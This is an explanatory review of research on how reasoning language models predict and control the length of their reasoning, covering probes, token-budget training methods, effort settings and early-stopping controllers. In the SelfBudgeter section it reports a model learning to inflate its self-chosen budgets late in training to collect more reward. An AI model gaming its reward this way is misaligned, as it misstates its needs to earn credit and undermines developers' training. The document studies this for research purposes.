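In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested four ordinary language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They tested each model in a base version, trained only to continue text, and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Their probes, which were small nonlinear networks, predicted the length of a response from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. Nonlinear probes give weaker evidence than linear probes about what the model itself has computed.

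The researchers also asked the fine-tuned models to estimate their answer's length in tokens before answering. Base models saw worked examples with the correct lengths. The researchers scored the estimates with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates rank the responses by length in exactly the right order and around 0 if the order is unrelated. The base models scored close to zero. Most fine-tuned models did only slightly better, and the probes did far better than either.

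These models could not reliably tell which of their answers would be longer. Unfamiliarity with tokens as a unit cannot fully explain this, because a model that always guessed half the true length would still have a perfect rank correlation between guessed and true lengths.

The comparison favours the probes in two ways, though. They were trained on many prompts paired with the true length of the response, while the fine-tuned models were not. The researchers also scored each forecast against a response from a separate run, in which they had not asked the model for a forecast. Asking for one changes the prompt and may change the length of the response, so a forecast could be accurate for the response that followed it and still count as wrong.

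Training narrows the gap. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues fine-tuned their three reasoning models to state their progress, from 0 to 100%, after each segment of reasoning. The best version of Qwen3-4B missed its true progress by about 16 percentage points on maths problems. Neither the stated figures nor the probes were consistently more accurate across the three models.

Much of this ability may again come from typical lengths. On traces under 16,000 tokens, a progress estimate that divided the tokens written so far by the average length for the problem set was off by 18.8 points, against 14.4 for the best fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. On longer traces the gap was much larger, 36.7 points against 19.4, which suggests that the model had learned something beyond position. But on a set of logic puzzles, estimates based only on length were often more accurate than the trained models.

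The 16-point error leaves room for improvement, because chance accounts for only a small part of it. When the original Qwen3-4B continued the same partial trace eight times, the progress implied by each continuation differed from the average by only 2.7 points.

### Unstated knowledge or a regularity in the text?

Dong and colleagues lean towards the interpretation that the model encodes roughly how much it will write but cannot report it. They describe this gap as a discrepancy between implicit planning and explicit self-awareness. However, their definition of planning is weak. They count a model as planning its response whenever a probe predicts some property of that response better than chance, and a probe could do this by detecting the type of question.

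Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a more direct argument in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*. They reason that if a model can determine when to end its response, its internal states must already carry signals about the eventual length. This holds near the end of the response but not necessarily earlier, because a model could decide at each token whether the text is complete without estimating when it will be.

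The other interpretation is that probes use regularities any observer could learn, such as that hard questions get long answers and that "Wait" comes before more text. Operators of language models already use such regularities to schedule requests. They run small separate models that predict response length from the prompt alone. These predictors have no access to the internal states of the model that writes the response, so their success is not evidence that it has self-knowledge.

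A forecast from the model's own states that no outside predictor could match would favour the first interpretation. Xie and colleagues found that a predictor using internal states had 55% less error than one of these small separate models. But LenVM did better still, with an average relative error of 26.9% on maths prompts for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 32.6% for the method of Xie and colleagues. LenVM isn't entirely independent of the model, since it started as a model from the same Qwen2.5 family, and it received far more training than a probe. Still, given its result, nobody has yet shown that a model's own states offer a better forecast than careful observation from outside.

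The evidence currently favours a modest version of the second interpretation. The hidden states of these models contain a rough forecast of the remaining length. Much of the forecast reflects the kind of question and the position in the response, and some of it reflects what the model has written so far. This is not yet knowledge, if knowledge requires stating the remaining length correctly or fitting output to it. Models not trained for this task state the length inaccurately, and no experiment has shown that they use the forecast to decide when to stop.

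The missing experiment would change the length signal that the model itself produces. A researcher could take a response with 50 tokens left, replace only its length signal with the one from a point where 300 were left, and see whether the ending moved. Gurnee and colleagues did something similar by swapping one character count for another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which changed where the model broke the line. If the same held for whole responses, the length signal would help determine when the model stops, although the model might still not understand what produces that signal.

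## How are models trained to think for a set number of tokens?

Researchers can train a model to follow a requested length by rewarding responses that match a number in the prompt. A rough internal forecast of length does not give a model this ability on its own. A model could earn the reward in at least three ways. It could learn a style for each number, writing tersely for a small one and checking its work for a large one. It could keep a running count of the tokens it has written and finish as the count nears the target. It could also forecast how many tokens each approach to the problem would take and choose one that fits. All three produce responses of roughly the right length, so researchers cannot tell from length control alone which one a model has learned.

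### Asking in the prompt

The easiest method is to state the budget in the prompt and leave the model unchanged. *SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) credits TALE (Tingxu Han and colleagues, December 2024) with introducing the idea of a token budget, but says that TALE does not effectively hold a model's output to a given budget.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) likewise reports that DeepSeek's R1 did not reliably keep to a budget stated in its prompt. R1 could also fall far short of a requested length. In one example, a prompt asked for at least 30,000 words and stated that R1's context window had room for them. R1 wrote in its chain of thought that this length was infeasible and planned a much shorter reply. Yet it wrote a chain of thought of nearly 30,000 tokens when another prompt gave it a series of maths problems. These are single examples, and 30,000 words would take more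 tokens than that, but giving R1 more problems to solve apparently lengthened its output when asking for a high word count had not.

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, measured how much the number itself matters. They gave Alibaba's Qwen3-14B a prompt that stated a token limit and asked for concise reasoning, and they varied the limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens. The prompt shortened typical reasoning by 12–17%, but the size of the limit made almost no difference. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the median length rose only from 3,740.5 to 3,925 tokens while the limit grew 32-fold. On 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, the median stayed between 881 and 929. The fitted relationship on GPQA was

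length ∝ limit^0.012,

so doubling the limit lengthened the reasoning by less than 1%.

Tight limits are more revealing than generous ones, which a model can meet without shortening its usual output. Qwen3-14B stayed within a 512-token limit on 1.9% of the GPQA questions. It stayed within a 16,384-token limit on 99.2%, because that limit was well above what it usually wrote.

A second experiment on MMLU-Pro compared eight instructions with an ordinary prompt. Some stated the limit, one mentioned a limited budget without giving a number, and one contained an irrelevant number. The most effective instruction asked the model to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer. It cut the median length from 1,083 to 679 tokens. When the researchers stopped every run at 512 tokens, it raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5%, which was 2.3 to 3.4 points better than the prompts that stated a limit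 or an exact stopping point. Stating the true stopping point instead of a wrong one changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

Qwen3-14B therefore responded to the request for brevity, but the specific number had little effect. A single brief style was enough to produce this behavior, without counting tokens or predicting length. Larger or more recent models may follow numbers better without special training.

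### A reward for hitting the target

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to follow the number. Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Each step goes as follows:

1. The software picks a target between 100 and 4,000 tokens at random and adds it to a maths problem, for example "Think for 1500 tokens."
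2. The model writes several responses to this prompt.
3. The software checks each answer, counts the tokens and calculates a reward.
4. The training algorithm, called GRPO, compares each reward with the average for the group and makes the better responses more likely.

The reward is

r = 1[correct] − α|n_target − n_actual|,

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is 0.0003. A correct answer that runs 500 tokens over its target earns 1 − 0.0003 × 500 = 0.85, while a wrong answer exactly on target earns 0. A correct answer would have to miss its target by more than 3,333 tokens to score below that wrong one, so correctness nearly always outweighs length. Length still affects training, because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. If the model answers an easy problem correctly every time, length is all that separates a good response from a bad one.

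This version, L1-Exact, spends the same number of tokens on easy and hard problems. A second version, L1-Max, treats the number as an upper limit. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) gives its instruction as "Think for maximum N tokens." Its reward is

r = 1[correct] × clip(α(n_target − n_actual) + 0.5, 0, 1),

where "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. If α is again 0.0003, a correct answer earns 0.5 when it lands exactly on the limit, 0.35 when it runs 500 tokens over, and 0.65 when it finishes 500 tokens early. A wrong answer earns nothing at any length. L1-Max can therefore gain by stopping early on an easy problem, and a small overrun still scores better than a wrong answer.

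Aggarwal and Welleck trained DeepScaleR-1.5B on about 40,000 maths problems. L1-Exact was about 1% less accurate than a version trained with the same 4,000-token maximum but no length target, and L1-Max matched that version. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1-Exact and L1-Max both scored 20 to 25 points higher than s1, a method that forces the reasoning to end or continue. In a comparison of short responses, L1-Max averaged 47.8% on four maths benchmarks with 816 tokens per response, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o averaged 45.6% with 840.

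The reported average length error on maths problems is about 3%. This measures how far the average response length is from the target, so responses that are too long cancel out those that are too short. The root-mean-square error, in which they don't cancel out, was about six times as large.

| Type of problem | Average error | Root-mean-square error | Average error after 500 more steps | Root-mean-square error after 500 more steps |
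|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 3.01% | 18.44% | 3.15% | 10.04% |
| General reasoning | 21.22% | 31.37% | 10.89% | 16.77% |
| General knowledge | 40.54% | 42.61% | 23.57% | 33.48% |

The extra training made L1 more precise on every type of problem, but slightly less accurate at large budgets. Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, used a similar length reward for its reasoning model INTELLECT-2 in 2025.

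L1 seems to have partly learned to change its style of reasoning with the target length. Words associated with self-correction and checking appeared about twice as often in its 4,096-token responses as in its 512-token ones. In one example, L1 had to find the largest real part of a complex expression, which is √(324² + 432²) = 540. With a target of 512 tokens, it reached this square root but added the squares incorrectly and answered 625.6. With a target of 3,600, it added them correctly and checked the result.

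The errors outside maths also fit this account. A running count would work equally well in any subject, whereas habits learned on maths problems might produce a different length elsewhere. However, even a model that counted perfectly could stop early if it had nothing more to write. Aggarwal and Welleck found the largest errors on general-knowledge questions with high targets, where long reasoning is mostly unnecessary. L1 may have tracked its length on these questions and stopped anyway, because its training rewarded accuracy more than meeting the target length.

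After extra training, L1 has a root-mean-square length error of 10% on maths problems. It probably achieves this by adjusting as it writes or by planning for each problem. Using one fixed style for each requested number of tokens could not easily explain the result, because problems differ in how much working they need and the lengths would vary widely.

### Announcing what remains

Software can report progress during the response so that the model doesn't have to count tokens. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with eight special tokens, which mark that 7/8, 6/8 and so on of the budget remain. The prompt states the budget, and the software inserts the next marker after each eighth of it, so a 4,000-token budget has a marker every 500 tokens. Because the markers stand for fractions, the same eight work for any budget.

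The model first has to learn what the markers mean. Wen and colleagues took about 41,000 problems with written solutions and gave each a budget by rounding the solution's length up to the next multiple of 50, so a solution of 1,234 tokens got a budget of 1,250. They then inserted the markers and trained the model to reproduce the marked solutions. Each solution ends at or just before its limit, so the last marker comes shortly before a natural ending.

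Reinforcement learning follows, with 70% of the reward for a correct answer, 15% for the right format and 15% for length. The length part is

max(1 − γ((B − n)/B)², 0),

where n is the length of the response and γ is 1 for a response within the budget and 16 for one over it. With a budget of 4,000, a response of 3,000 tokens gets a length score of 0.94, while a response of 5,000 gets 0. Overrunning by a quarter thus costs far more than stopping a quarter early. Training begins with a budget of 6,000 tokens and continues with 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000, on the assumption that short complete answers are harder to write. A final stage mixes all four budgets so that the model doesn't lose its skill at the larger ones.

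BudgetThinker trained two small models that had learned to reason from R1's outputs. It compared them with the original models and with ThinkPrune, which also trains a model to reason within a budget but without markers. On two of three maths benchmarks, BudgetThinker's accuracy was on average 4.2% higher than the original's and 5.7% higher than ThinkPrune's. On the hardest benchmark, AIME 2024, the scores were close, at 28.90% for BudgetThinker, 28.88% for the original and 27.80% for ThinkPrune with 10,000 tokens.

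BudgetThinker also finished within its budget more often than the original model and used more of the budget than ThinkPrune, which tended to stop early. Much of BudgetThinker's adherence came from training on small budgets. The smaller model finished within a 2,000-token budget on 47.0% of problems after the 6,000-token training stage and on 86.8% after the 2,000-token stage. Its accuracy at that budget rose from 79.6% to 83.6%. The share of problems finished within 10,000 tokens also rose, from 85.6% to 98.6%, although no stage had used so large a budget, so the model had become briefer in general as well as better at following a particular limit.

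The final mixed stage lowered the share of responses that finished within the 2,000-token limit to 79.8%. For the rest, the software ended the reasoning at the limit and allowed 50 tokens for an answer. BudgetThinker's accuracy figures include these forced answers.

To test the markers, Wen and colleagues trained a version without them, which was less accurate. They also tried markers at fixed intervals and found that every 250 tokens worked better than every 50, though the eight fractional markers worked best. More frequent markers give the model a more precise count, but the 50-token version had to learn up to 200 different markers, which may have been too many, and the extra markers may have interrupted the reasoning.

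BudgetThinker can do well by recognising the latest marker, without keeping an internal count of tokens. It also does not need to forecast how many more tokens it will use, since it could have learned to start concluding whenever a late marker appears.

### Letting the model set its own budget

SelfBudgeter trains a model to choose a token budget before it solves a problem. Li and colleagues first fine-tune the model on 3,630 solved problems. Each example opens with a budget field that contains the actual length of the solution after it, so the model learns to write a plausible budget and then a solution of about that length. Users can fill in the field themselves to set the limit.

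Reinforcement learning then rewards a correct answer, a modest budget, and a solution whose length is close to the budget. To judge whether a budget is modest, Li and colleagues record whether the original model answers each problem correctly and how many tokens it uses. If it answers correctly in 900 tokens, SelfBudgeter loses 0.4 points for setting a budget above 900. If the original model answers incorrectly, any budget is acceptable, because nobody knows how many tokens a correct answer would need.

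The third part allows a tolerance α around the budget b. The reward is highest at the shortest permitted length, (1 − α)b, for a correct solution and at the longest, (1 + α)b, for a wrong one, to encourage more thorough reasoning. Before any budget penalty, correct solutions score between 0.5 and 1 and wrong ones between −0.5 and 0, so a correct solution always scores higher.

Under this design, the model can increase its reward by announcing a larger budget than it needs. Suppose α is 0.5 and the model can solve a problem in 500 tokens. If it announces a budget of 500, the solution earns 0.75. If it announces 1,000, the same solution is the shortest length permitted and earns 1. When Li and colleagues used a loose fixed tolerance, the model learned to inflate its budgets late in training. With a tight fixed tolerance, the budget quickly collapsed to the response length, and the model did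 not learn to budget well. They therefore reduced α steadily from 6 to 0.1 during training, which leaves little to gain from inflation by the end.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1.5B model | 73.09% | 2,865 | 74.93% | 5,327 | 22.22% | 14,444 |
| Rewards for format and correctness only | 84.58% | 1,258 | 76.27% | 3,123 | 20.00% | 11,095 |
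| SelfBudgeter | 84.10% | 1,232 | 78.47% | 2,327 | 21.11% | 4,288 |

SelfBudgeter used far fewer tokens than the original model with little or no loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, however, rewards for format and correctness alone achieved almost the same result. The budget terms made a much larger difference on the hard AIME problems, where they cut the average length from about 11,100 tokens to 4,300.

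Li and colleagues examined GSM8K solutions that SelfBudgeter had shortened by more than 30%. Of the 381 cases that both models got right, 96% became shorter because SelfBudgeter dropped filler such as "Hmm, okay", and 4% because it found a more efficient solution.

The model's choice of budget looks more like a forecast. In four versions of SelfBudgeter, average budgets rose with the difficulty of the problems. In the version that kept to its budgets best, more than 95% of solutions were within 50% of the budget the model chose. On MATH500, each extra token in the budget was associated with 1.025 extra tokens in the solution. That version was less accurate than others. It scored 63.5% on MATH, compared with 74.2% for a version that began with harder examples and stayed within the same margin 78.4% of the time.

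A solution can closely match its budget because the model predicted the length or because it wrote to fit the number. Li and colleagues partly separated these explanations by setting the budget themselves, with values from 50 to 2,000. Solution length rose only moderately with the budget, and harder problems led to longer solutions at the same budget. When the model sets its own budget, the problem's difficulty can affect both the budget and the solution's length, so the two match more closely than they would from the budget's effect alone. The experiment suggests that the budget partly predicts the solution's length and partly controls it. As with the probes, the prediction may depend on little more than recognising the type of problem.

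### A budget that never reaches the model

*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a token budget only during training. It trains the model to maximise the reward for correct answers while keeping the average response within B tokens. Individual responses can be longer, so the model can use more tokens on hard problems and fewer on easy ones.

Each response has a cost that is zero up to the budget and rises in proportion to any excess. For a response of n tokens, the training reward is

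r = 1[correct] − λ × max((n − B)/B, 0),

where λ sets the price of going over. Methods such as L1 fix this kind of weight in advance. LACONIC changes it after every batch of responses:

λ ← λ + η(n̄/B − 1),

where n̄ is the average length in the batch and η is a small step size. The software also keeps λ between zero and a ceiling.

With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a λ of 0.2, a correct response of 3,000 tokens is 50% over budget, so its reward is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the batch averages 3,000 tokens and η is 0.002, λ rises by 0.001, which slightly increases the penalty on long responses in the next batch. When the average falls below 2,000, λ falls, and if it reaches zero, the model trains on correctness alone. The ceiling on λ keeps a correct but long response from scoring below a short wrong one.

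The length penalty has to be the same for all responses under the budget. In an earlier design, the reward increased the further a response fell below the budget, and the model soon began producing extremely short, useless output.

Liu and colleagues compared several ways of training DeepScaleR-1.5B, the model behind L1. The figures are averages over four maths benchmarks.

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens |
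|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.06% | 5,176 |
| GRPO with no length term | 48.40% | 3,484 |
| L1-Exact | 44.56% | 3,904 |
| L1-Max | 45.42% | 2,231 |
| ThinkPrune | 49.71% | 2,819 |
| LACONIC, budget of 2,000 | 50.28% | 2,462 |

LACONIC cut response length by 52% and lost less than a point of accuracy. L1-Max's responses were slightly shorter than LACONIC's, but it lost more than five points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to L1 because it lets the user choose a new length for every request, while a developer has to retrain LACONIC to change its budget.

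Training without any length term also shortened the responses by a third, probably because the software cut off responses at 4,000 tokens during training.

LACONIC's responses exceeded the budget on average across these benchmarks. They averaged 3,976 tokens on AIME 2024 and 1,556 on the easier MATH problems. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the overall average was 1,643. The constraint applies to the average over the training problems, so it doesn't guarantee that responses will stay within the budget on a harder set of problems or on any single request.

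A LACONIC model needs only a general tendency to reason briefly and some sensitivity to a problem's difficulty, because its prompt doesn't specify a number of tokens to aim for.

### How effort settings work

Effort settings give the model a label instead of the number that L1 uses. Raschka reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026 in three sizes, each have roughly five or six settings. One of them, Ultra, uses a similar level of effort to another, Max, but speeds up the work with four subagents. A setting can therefore change how the harness organises the work as well as how long the model reasons. *ThinkDial* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) offers an open recipe for training discrete modes like those of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and describes controlling reasoning effort as a significant challenge in practice.

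LACONIC's λ suggests one way to train an effort setting, though this is an illustration and not an account of how any company trains its models. A developer could put the effort label in the prompt and apply a different penalty per token for each label. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point of reward, and every 1,000 tokens subtract 0.1 points at low effort and 0.01 at high effort. If another 1,000 tokens would raise the chance of a correct answer by five percentage points, they would add 0.05 points to the expected reward before the penalty. The model would do best to stop at low effort and continue at high effort. It would need to estimate whether more reasoning is likely to help, but it wouldn't need a target length or a count of the tokens used.

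Carlon and colleagues tested the effort settings of two gpt-oss models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters. They ran each question at low or medium effort, then cut off a high-effort run on the same question at the length where the lower-effort reasoning had ended. Answers from the completed lower-effort runs were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than those from the shortened high-effort runs.

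That gap seems to arise mainly because the model commits to an answer sooner at low effort, and less because it makes more progress per token. The researchers also stopped all runs at 512 tokens and separated finished from unfinished ones. Most of the advantage of lower effort came from runs that had already finished. Where both the low-effort and high-effort runs were still going, the differences were smaller, and neither effort level was consistently better. High effort could still reach higher accuracy if the runs were allowed to finish.

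This pattern differs from L1's, where longer targets brought more checking. A gpt-oss model could produce it by using a higher certainty threshold for stopping when effort is set to high. The experiment measured only answers and stopping points, so it doesn't show whether the model does this.

### Telling a style, a count and a forecast apart

The simplest experiment changes only the number of tokens the prompt asks for. When Carlon and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B, the length of its reasoning barely changed. Aggarwal and Welleck tested L1 at 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens, and its average length on maths problems followed the target closely. L1 has therefore learned more than to be brief whenever a prompt mentions a limit. But this test can't show whether a model keeps a running count of its tokens, because a model that had learned a suitable style for each number would also pass.

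A researcher could test whether L1 keeps a running count of its tokens by inserting text partway through a response. Suppose L1 has a target of 2,000 tokens and has written 1,000. The researcher pastes in 400 tokens of irrelevant text and lets the model continue. L1 should write about 600 more tokens if it is keeping count, but about 1,000 more if it is only writing in a style suited to 2,000-token responses. The pasted text might also confuse the model and change the length for other reasons, so the researcher would need to vary the amount of text and check that the remaining length falls by the amount added. Aggarwal and Welleck did not run a test of this kind.

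BudgetThinker allows a cleaner test of whether a model keeps its own count of tokens, because the software controls the markers that show how much of the budget remains. The software could insert the marker for 1/8 remaining when half the budget is left. A model that relies on the markers should then finish early, while one that keeps its own count should be less affected. Wen and colleagues removed the markers but did not report using false ones, so their results show that the markers help, but not whether the model also counts.

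To test whether SelfBudgeter can forecast the length of its solution, researchers would have to keep the budget it chooses from influencing that solution. They could delete the budget after the model generates it, then have the model write the solution with the field empty. If the solution's length still matched the deleted number, the model would have predicted it, but if the match disappeared, the number must have been steering the solution. As with the probes, the model's number would also have to predict the length more accurately than an outside predictor that reads only the question. Li and colleagues changed the budget but did not report deleting it.

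None of these tests requires training a model from scratch. Aggarwal and Welleck have released L1 and its code, so other researchers could try the pasted-text experiment on it.

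## How is the decision to stop thinking made?

A reasoning model ends its chain of thought by writing a special end-of-thinking token, then writes its answer. The network gives this token some probability at every step, so the model's own output determines when thinking stops unless something interferes. Developers can also let outside software make this decision, either by only counting tokens or by reading the model's trial answers or hidden states and ending the thinking once the answer appears correct. Reasoning length can therefore be controlled well even if the model doesn't track its own token use.

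### Stopping by a counter

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) introduced budget forcing, which imposes a minimum or maximum length on the reasoning. Its model, s1-32B, is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. If the reasoning reaches the maximum, the software adds the end-of-thinking token, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model must answer from its reasoning so far. If the model starts to end its reasoning before the minimum, the software blocks that token and adds "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After the software added "Wait", the model checked the word again and found three.

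Inserting "Wait" when s1-32B tried to stop thinking raised its score on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more of the 30 competition problems. The gain levelled off at six insertions, and too many could send the model into repetitive loops. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found the benefit inconsistent because performance rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth. It attributed most or all of the relationship between length and accuracy to the runs that the software cut short. Accuracy can rise with budget simply because small budgets make the model worse.

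Forcing s1-32B to stop thinking kept it within its token limit in all five evaluations, while stating the limit in the prompt worked in only two. Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that the model could not reliably count tokens, even after being trained to. When they limited the number of reasoning steps instead, the model wrote longer steps.

*Token Budget Saturation* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026) describes such a counter, which starts at the first token of reasoning. As with an output cap, the model gets no warning before the counter reaches the budget. The software then sets the score of every token except the end-of-thinking token to minus infinity, which gives the end-of-thinking token a probability of 1.

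DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was tested on 200 problems from each of three maths benchmarks, with budgets from 256 to 4,096 tokens and with no budget except a ceiling of 10,000 tokens on the whole response. On GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy barely changed with the budget, and 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to reach 95% of the model's accuracy without a budget.

That result probably underestimates how much reasoning the model needs. The budget covered only the chain of thought, so the model could continue reasoning in its answer. For MATH-500, the 95% confidence interval for the sufficient budget ran from 256 to 4,096 tokens, the whole range tested. Accuracy without a budget was also suspiciously low, at 74.0% on GSM8K and 62.5% on MATH-500. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si et al., 2025) reports 89.6% and 87.4% for the same model. If something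 in the set-up lowered accuracy at every budget, it could also have hidden the benefit of longer reasoning.

On problems from past AIME contests, the model ended its reasoning by itself in 56.5% of runs, after about 4,100 tokens on average, and 96.5% of these answers were correct. In the other 43.5%, it was still reasoning at 10,000 tokens, and only 11.5% of those runs were correct. Oladri and colleagues always picked the most probable next token, which DeepSeek advises against because it can cause repetition, so the share of unfinished runs may be lower in normal use.

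Runs that finish are more likely to be correct, but forcing an unfinished run to end would not necessarily make it correct. Similarly, when Muennighoff and colleagues sampled s1-32B repeatedly until every run fit under a chosen length, accuracy was higher for shorter limits. They suggest that short runs tend to be ones where the model took the right approach from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking.

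### How accuracy falls as the cap tightens

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tested six larger models under caps on the length of the whole response. The table shows their average accuracy on four maths benchmarks, where K means about a thousand tokens. The models are ordered by how much they wrote under the loosest cap.

| Model | Average tokens at 32K | 32K | 16K | 8K | 4K | 1K |
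|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 4,844 | 91.4% | 90.4% | 73.8% | 58.6% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 8,472 | 88.0% | 77.3% | 60.2% | 42.8% | 7.6% |
| Hunyuan3 | 9,552 | 81.5% | 70.7% | 60.6% | 46.3% | 22.4% |
| Step-Flash | 10,147 | 80.2% | 71.7% | 63.2% | 53.4% | 25.8% |
| GLM-Air | 11,278 | 86.1% | 71.7% | 49.6% | 28.3% | 2.4% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 15,207 | 80.0% | 55.9% | 38.5% | 21.0% | 0.1% |

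Zeng and colleagues found that models with concise reasoning lose less accuracy as the token cap tightens. Halving the cap from 32K to 16K lowered Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy by one point and Qwen-3.6-Plus's by 24 points. However, average length doesn't fully predict accuracy under a tight cap. Step-Flash used twice as many tokens as Gemini-3-Flash at 32K but was far more accurate at 1K, because it solved many of the easier problems in a few hundred tokens and wrote at length only on hard ones.

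The collapse at 1K suggests that these caps simply cut responses off, often before the model had answered. Budget forcing avoids this by leaving room for an answer. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) argues that how a model uses extra tokens matters more than how many it gets. It estimates that another 512 thinking tokens after a cut-off would add at most two percentage points of accuracy, because the model would use them to continue reasoning. On runs with truncated thinking, its method, IRIS, was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a rival method that used nearly as many tokens.

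### What another 1,000 tokens are worth

If a correct answer is worth V, and another 1,000 tokens raise the probability of a correct answer by Δp at a price of c, those tokens are worth buying when

V × Δp > c.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 cents. Zeng and colleagues list a price of $3 per million output tokens for Gemini-3-Flash in September 2026, so 1,000 tokens cost 0.3 cents and are worth buying if they raise accuracy by at least three percentage points. Raising the cap from 4K to 8K tokens increased accuracy by 15.2 points and average length by 1,246 tokens. That is about 12 points per 1,000 tokens, which is worth 1.2 cents, or four times the price. GPT-5.6 Sol costs $20 per million tokens, so the same 1,000 tokens would have to raise accuracy by 20 points.

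These are averages over many runs, but a stopping decision concerns only one. Another 1,000 tokens gain nothing if the model has already found the right answer or is stuck in a loop. A token counter can't distinguish these runs from those where more thinking would help. Software that could distinguish them would save tokens with little loss of accuracy.

Looking only at the next 1,000 tokens can also be a mistake. On the AIME problems, Qwen-3.6-Plus scored 0% at 4K, 0% at 8K, 10.0% at 16K and 56.7% at 32K. A controller at 4K that considered only the next few thousand tokens would stop, because accuracy was no higher at 8K. But raising the cap from 8K to 32K used about 17,900 more tokens per problem, which cost 3 cents at that model's price and produced an accuracy gain worth 5.7 cents. To choose correctly, the controller would need an estimate of the cost to go.

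### Asking for a trial answer

The method of Yang and colleagues, called DEER, checks whether the model already has an answer it is confident in. It needs no extra training and works as follows:

1. The software watches for words such as "Wait", which often mark a move from one line of thought to another.
2. At such a word, it pauses the reasoning and prompts the model for a final answer.
3. It takes the highest probability in the model's prediction at each token of this trial answer and computes the geometric mean.
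4. If the mean is above 0.95, the software ends the reasoning and the model writes its conclusion. Otherwise it deletes the trial answer and the reasoning continues.

If a trial answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.93, the confidence is √(0.99 × 0.93) ≈ 0.96, so the model stops reasoning. If the second probability were 0.88, the confidence would be about 0.93 and the model would continue.

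Models often have the right answer early in their reasoning. On MATH-500, a model already had the right answer after a fifth of its reasoning steps for 60.8% of the problems it eventually got right. On the harder science questions of GPQA, the figure was 35.1%. The table shows how DEER affected Qwen3-14B.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, full reasoning | Tokens, full reasoning | Accuracy, DEER | Tokens, DEER |
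|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.1% | 2,047 | 95.3% | 840 |
| MATH-500 | 93.8% | 4,508 | 94.0% | 3,074 |
| AMC 2023 | 95.0% | 7,139 | 95.0% | 4,763 |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 10,859 | 76.7% | 7,619 |
| GPQA Diamond | 60.1% | 7,339 | 57.6% | 2,898 |

DEER saved about 43% of the tokens overall and lost accuracy only on GPQA. Even that loss could be worth accepting if a correct answer is worth 10 cents and tokens cost $3 per million. The 2.5-point drop in accuracy would then cost an average of a quarter of a cent per question, while the 4,441 tokens saved would be worth 1.3 cents. However, generating the trial answers takes time, especially in programming, where an answer may be a long piece of code.

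A rival method, Dynasor-CoT, stops the model when three trial answers in a row agree, regardless of their probabilities. It was about as accurate as DEER on Qwen3-14B but saved only 14% of the tokens, because it had to wait for the repeats. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes another variant, which measures the entropy of the trial answer. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possibilities, and the method stops the model when the average entropy falls below a threshold.

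According to *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers, so DEER also requires the model to produce the end-of-thinking token by itself after the trial answer. The paper tested the two conditions separately on MATH-500 and found that the token alone was a more accurate guide than confidence alone.

DEER may also need a reasonably capable model. When Zeng and colleagues applied it to the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, average accuracy fell from 40.7% to 16.0%. Accuracy was exactly 0% on two of the four benchmarks, so part of the drop may come from a fault in their version of the method.

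### Reading correctness from hidden states

A controller can also use the model's hidden states to estimate whether an answer is right. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the reasoning of six open models into chunks that each ended in an intermediate answer. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label each answer as right or wrong, then trained small probes to predict the label from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the chunk. Many of the best probes were linear.

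A probe's AUC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, probes reached 0.84 on MATH and 0.82 on GSM8K. The probes' scores were also well calibrated on most datasets, meaning that answers with a score of 0.8 were right about 80% of the time. Probes trained on one of the two maths datasets worked well on the other but poorly on logic puzzles, where the GSM8K probe's AUC fell to 0.56.

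Plain accuracy is less informative here. A probe on MATH reached about 79% accuracy at its best, but a rule that approved every intermediate answer would have scored about 77%, because that share of the answers was correct.

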